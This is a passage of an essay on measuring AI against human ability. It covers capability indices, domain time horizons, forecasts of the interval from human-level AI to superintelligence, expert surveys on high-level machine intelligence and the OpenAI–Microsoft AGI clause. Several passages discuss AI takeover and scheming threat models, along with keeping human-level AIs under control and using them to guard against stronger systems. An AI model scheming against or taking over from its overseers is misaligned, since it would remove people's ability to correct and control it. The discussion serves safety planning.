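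These dates cover only technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The lab left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI, because including them made the average person look more capable than an expert. Most groups of people have only two to four scores. The "top performers" have two, one from a winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab's 95% interval for when AI will match them runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about how good the top performers are. The projection already looks too late for mathematics, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with a mathematician guiding it. One commenter objected that the average person is still employable, and the lab agrees that these scores don't show AI can replace anyone at work.

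The lab's later version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), gives separate results for different skills:

- On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 has been above all the human groups. This mostly reflects broad recall, since even specialists with doctorates got only 43% on one chemistry test, while the best model got 81%.
- On long tasks that require a series of actions, AI reached the level of a skilled generalist around August 2026. The lab expects it to pass panels of experts by mid-2027.
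- On abstract puzzles, AI had probably passed the average person. The lab expects it to reach specialists by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.

The dates for the last two are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker. It ran its statistical model ten times, and in four of the runs AI was still below the average person at puzzles but about to pass everyone at long tasks.

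The pace varies widely between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates how quickly the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing, measured by how long they take people. That length doubled about every three months for contest mathematics, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take two and a half years in mathematics and nearly 17 in driving. Performance on computer use by mouse and keyboard was about two years behind performance on more intellectual tasks, but was improving at a similar pace.

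On the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's models probably went from far below the average tester to above the average in about half a year. So language models have passed through some parts of the human range in months and others in years. They are too recent to have taken decades, as chess programs did.

### The dispute over a human-level period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, claimed in its essay *The Problem* that almost as soon as AI can do something at all, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. A critic replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, writing essays and recognising dogs in pictures, among other things.

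A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated but thought the claim was nearly true for a narrow enough task. Suppose a business needs to spot dogs in photographs with an error rate below 10%. AlexNet wasn't good enough, but a few years later other programs were, and they were also faster and cheaper than people and never got tired. So for this business, AI went from useless to clearly better than a person in one step.

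That does happen, but the example leaves out the slow part by measuring only from when AI is already good enough to use. In another discussion, a commenter called the general claim a tautology. People tend to say that AI has learned a task only when it beats the best humans, and nobody announced that AI could play Go when it was as good as a decent amateur.

The defender proposed a milder version, in which AI becomes competitive with professionals and, within a handful of years, people can no longer compete with it. Go fits this well, but chess doesn't. The defender considered chess an outlier because simple search methods made it easy for early computers to play at all.

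The critics cared about this sentence because a few years of roughly human-level AI could change what people do about superintelligence. During those years, there might be AIs about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work. The public would see from these AIs that far more capable ones could follow. Researchers could study how the AIs misbehave, and use them to do safety research, guard against stronger systems, or do jobs too risky to give a superintelligence. Human-level AIs might themselves be dangerous, but the critics thought people could probably keep them under control.

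One critic thought a three-year period of this kind would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another gave a 35% chance that AI won't start scheming until some time after it surpasses top experts and people will use the time in between to hand safety research over to it.

The essay's defenders doubted that the extra time would help so much. One compared AI to a dragon being raised by a city. Looking after the dragon while it is small doesn't show whether the city will survive once it can defeat the army, and the city gets only one attempt at that. Another defender thought people were too confident about how the period would unfold. He or she also thought the plans for using the extra time were likely to fail for the same reasons as each other, so having many plans added little safety.

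The usefulness of this period would depend mainly on whether lessons from human-level AI still hold for much stronger AI, and the history of chess can't settle that. But the critics were right that the essay should have mentioned the period. Someone who expects three years with human-level AI will plan differently from someone who expects three weeks, even if both fear the same outcome.

### Forecasts of the interval

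The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts of how long this period will last. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. By December 2025, the project was less sure that the interval would be so short. In its forecast that month, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The corresponding estimates from the project's model alone were 26% and 43%.

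These estimates depend partly on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures in the past. The project used that record to estimate how quickly AI will get better at choosing experiments and learning from them. The main question is then whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each one after it takes b times as long as the last, n doublings take

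d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

months. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take 19 months, and no number of doublings takes more than 20. If b is 1.2, the central value in the December model, ten doublings take 13 years. In 38% of the project's simulations, b was below 1. This calculation leaves out extra computing power and better coding, which would shorten the 13 years.

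Events first seemed to support a slower passage. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, preliminary data suggested a pace of 75%.

The project's forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a small further change. But in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually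 all cognitive tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, less than a year will separate AI that can replace AI researchers from AI that can do all white-collar work.

They inferred from METR's report that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or their forecasting model was badly wrong, and they were not very confident about what was wrong with it.

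Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speedup. In a typical run of this kind, AI was already as good as the median AI researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026 and would need about five more months to match the best. That is far faster than any passage through the human range in the AI Impacts record. The date is later if the runs must also match the smaller speedup of May 2026.

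They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. That conclusion covers only one kind of work and is based mainly on evidence from one company.

Others have also come to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Christiano had earlier written one of the best-known arguments for a slow passage to superintelligence. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remain sceptical.

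If the period near human level lasts only a few months, governments will have to prepare before it begins, because agreeing on laws and treaties usually takes longer than that. They could decide what evidence would justify a pause and who would have the power to order one.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* suggests thinking about a series of transformations instead of one step to superintelligence. It defines AGI and superintelligence far enough apart that many changes could happen in between. This fits the record, since AI passed the best chess players in 2006 and specialists on technical questions about two decades later, and it still can't do most physical work. Governments could use lessons from one transformation to prepare for the next, but they would have little time if several came in one year, as the AI Futures Project thinks may happen in 2027.

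## How forecasts and contracts have used human level

Forecasters and companies have used human-level AI as a milestone for years, and their experience is a fair test of whether it is a meaningful one. Since 2016, Katja Grace and others have run large surveys asking AI researchers when human-level AI will be possible. Each survey asks this in two ways, and the answers differ by decades.

### Every task, or every job

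Some respondents forecast when the world will have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

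Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they meant high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to capture the popular idea of human-level AI. Their definition is stricter than an earlier survey's, which required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical person. HLMI therefore means AI that is at least human-level and costs no more than human workers.

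A 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 21% replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated it in 2022 and in 2023, when they added four more conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 people, of whom about 15% took part. It described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would be no more likely than others to answer.

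Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. FAOL should even come slightly earlier than HLMI, since it requires only that someone could build the machines. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people got the HLMI question and a different 774 got the FAOL question, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

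### Why the answers are 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point out two differences in how the survey presented the questions. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could do four particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest occupation to automate when they reached the question about all occupations.

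The other difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap. The average HLMI curve reaches 80% in about 2110, close to when the FAOL curve reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would need to think there is about a 38% chance that something like a war stops AI progress for good. Even then, the FAOL curve would have reached 20% before 2047, but it reached 20% in 2051.

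People may also think of tasks and occupations differently. A task sounds short and well defined, while a job includes deciding what to do next and answering for the result. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Respondents from Europe, North America and Asia all expected that machines would take at least 80 years to become able to do the job of an AI researcher. Yet respondents as a whole expected machines to be able to do every task, presumably including those in AI research, within 45 years. The contradiction therefore appears even for the single job that respondents knew best.

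Some respondents may have been forecasting adoption, even though the survey explicitly told them to ignore it, because "full automation of labour" (FAOL) sounds like a change in the economy. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents working through a 15-minute questionnaire could have read it the same way.

The raw answers from the 2023 survey, re-examined in Adamczewski's (2024) *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, suggest that many people thought FAOL might never happen. When the survey asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. When it asked how long FAOL would take to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years, but a few answers were so large that the mean was 784,000 years. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts cluster near 0% and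 near 100%. The survey's date of 2116 is roughly when the average of the two clusters passes 50%, so few people in either cluster may have believed in that date.

Even the form of the question affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second gave it the same chance within 17.

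*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used a much easier milestone than the 2016 survey's HLMI. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, so they could fail at up to a tenth of the tasks and still qualify. The change should have mattered a great deal, but according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date was 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 survey's date.

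The two surveys had different samples and were three years apart, so their results aren't strictly comparable. A survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the looser wording about "most professions" did get earlier dates, between 2040 and 2050. Still, researchers seem to have forecast a general idea of human-level AI without paying much attention to the exact definition, though the word "occupation" may have made them think of something else.

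Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, partly because the HLMI results have received far more publicity than the FAOL results, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date. The combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them is sensible if both questions are about the same event, but 2073 isn't a forecast of either event if respondents understood them as different.

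The surveys are more useful for showing how opinion changes, because the wording stays the same. However respondents interpreted the questions, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. It said in its October 2025 FAQ that the results would come soon, but it had still not published them on its blog in May 2026. The 2023 answers are therefore the latest from this series, and they have quickly become dated. In 2023, respondents gave AI less than a 50% chance of being able to solve a Millennium Prize problem within ten years. Three years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

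A different group of experts gave forecasts in April and May 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition allows a higher price than HLMI does and excludes physical work, but it requires greater skill than the 2019 survey did.

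The panel also uses an unusual test for whether AGI has arrived, which is whether more than half of its members agree that a system meets the definition. The members forecast when that will happen. This avoids testing thousands of occupations, but the members have to predict their own opinions as well as the technology.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the experts' date to about 2057.

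These forecasts may be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd checked only short-term forecasts, though, and people who underestimate the next 18 months could still be right about 2050.

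### An exam for human-level AI

Prediction platforms need questions that someone can eventually answer yes or no. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in December 2016, uses a two-hour exam to define human level.

The market *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* on Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces the rules. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from top universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students. The machine and the students can use the internet but cannot consult anyone else. Someone with no stake in the result marks the answers without knowing who wrote them.

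These rules settle most of the arguments over definitions by specifying the people, the subjects, the time limit and the judge, and by leaving out most of what people do. The machine doesn't have to handle anything physical, learn a job over several months, cost less than a graduate student, manage a project or notice that a customer is lying. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that exams are a poor guide to usefulness at work applies to nearly everything in this exam.

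The rules are also out of date. In 2016 they could reasonably give students internet access and assume that the machine wouldn't be available online. A student today could ask a chatbot, and an ordinary web search may put an AI's answer at the top of the page. Under Manifold's version, using other AI systems is banned and the organisers should remove AI-written answers from search results where they can.

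By October 2024, forecasters gave Anthony's question a 97.5% chance of resolving yes, and in November 2025 they gave it 96%. A forecast this close to certainty is little help in planning, because someone who expects a machine to pass next month and someone who expects it in 2038 would both say 96%. Manifold's question is more informative because its deadline is earlier, and traders there put the chance at 74%.

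Someone also has to hold the exam, which requires three experts, three willing students and a marker, and no company would make money from arranging it. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on research-level mathematics suggests that a current model would have a good chance of passing, but if nobody holds the exam, the question can stay open for years after a machine could pass. In that case, Manifold lets the market's creator decide how likely an existing AI would be to pass, which brings back the personal judgement that the exam was supposed to replace.

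A separate Metaculus question on the date of AGI has harder criteria. The system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who know what to look for use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. In June 2026 the forecast was November 2032. It had been 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

This test is poorly suited to recognising an AI that has surpassed human level. If an AI wrote 3,500 words a minute and could prove new theorems on request, judges would immediately know it wasn't human. To pass, it would have to type slowly, make mistakes and pretend not to know things. It could also fail because its developers had no interest in teaching it to pass as a person.

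### The last 1% of jobs

Forecasters could avoid artificial exams by asking about real jobs, for instance when AI will be able to replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. In an online discussion in 2026, an essayist who had written about AI forecasts objected that the answer would depend on exactly how hard the last 1% of those jobs are. Some may stay with people because the law requires a person to take responsibility, or because clients want a personal relationship. Those jobs could delay the date by years without affecting anything the forecaster cares about, such as how much time there is to make AI safe.

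A forecast's date can depend heavily on the exact threshold it uses. If the share of remote jobs that AI can't do halved every year, AI could do 90% of remote jobs after 3.3 years, 99% after 6.6 and 99.9% after ten, but it would never reach 100%. Each extra nine in the threshold would add 3.3 years to the forecast, though few people would notice whether AI could do 99% or 99.9% of them.

This problem affects FAOL more than any other milestone in the surveys, because FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable and respondents had just been asked to think of one of the last that would be. The expert panel's definition lets AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it still includes every non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could prevent the definition from being met. The panel's vote helps here, because panellists can decide that such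 an exception is too trivial to count.

The essay's author preferred to forecast the point at which AI could dramatically change civilisation, and gave three examples: when AI could take over from humanity, when it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. A critic replied that these differ a lot from one another and that people would argue for years over whether the first had happened. It is also hard to tell whether someone is permanently unemployable or just out of work.

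A vague milestone is good enough for someone deciding whether to change career, who needs to know whether AI will transform the world in about five years or about thirty. People who want to bet on it or sign a contract need more precision. The objection about the last 1% is also weaker when the remaining work is essential, as in the bottleneck models, because then the date when AI learns to do it matters. Lifland and colleagues avoid counting jobs. They consider AI a superhuman researcher, roughly, if a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI, and they expect this in 2027.

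### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement through OpenAI's announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

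The clause was meant to keep one investor from controlling AGI, which would have made it difficult for OpenAI to fulfill its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. But no court could easily decide whether a model had met the standard in OpenAI's charter, which was outperforming people at most paid work. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it for as long as possible.

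The companies tried at least two ways to make the clause workable. Under a 2023 agreement that The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected the investors' returns, but the ability to earn profits is harder to audit than the profits themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed, for example, about whether OpenAI's latest model could make that much over ten years.

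In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel removed the worst conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to apply a definition. In February 2026, the companies said the contract's definition of AGI hadn't changed.

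Two months later, the clause was gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement never uses the term AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge drew the same conclusion. Brockman confirmed this in September, saying that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

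The change came just over four months before Brockman told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived. If the clause had still been in force, a remark like that from OpenAI's president could have started a dispute over some of the world's most valuable technology. In 2019, when AGI seemed far away, the companies could sign a contract without agreeing on what AGI meant. By 2026 they could no longer put off the question, and they removed the clause.

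OpenAI and Microsoft had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, which the new agreement allows, and the cap on its payments may make the company more attractive to investors. Siegler thinks Microsoft gained by getting rid of the "AGI prenup". So the episode doesn't prove that such a clause can't work. A contract between two companies with opposite interests and billions at stake is also an unusually hard test for any definition.

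Fixed dates suit a licence, because both companies can plan around 2032 whatever AI can do by then. They would be a poor choice for most safety rules. If a law restricting AI that can design viruses took effect in 2032, a model that learned to do so in 2028 would go unrestricted for four years. The 2025 agreement is a better pattern, because part of it would have taken effect on the panel's decision or at a fixed date, whichever came first. A government could write a safety rule the same way, with a specific ability in place of AGI. An argument over whether a model had the ability could then delay the rule only until the fixed date.
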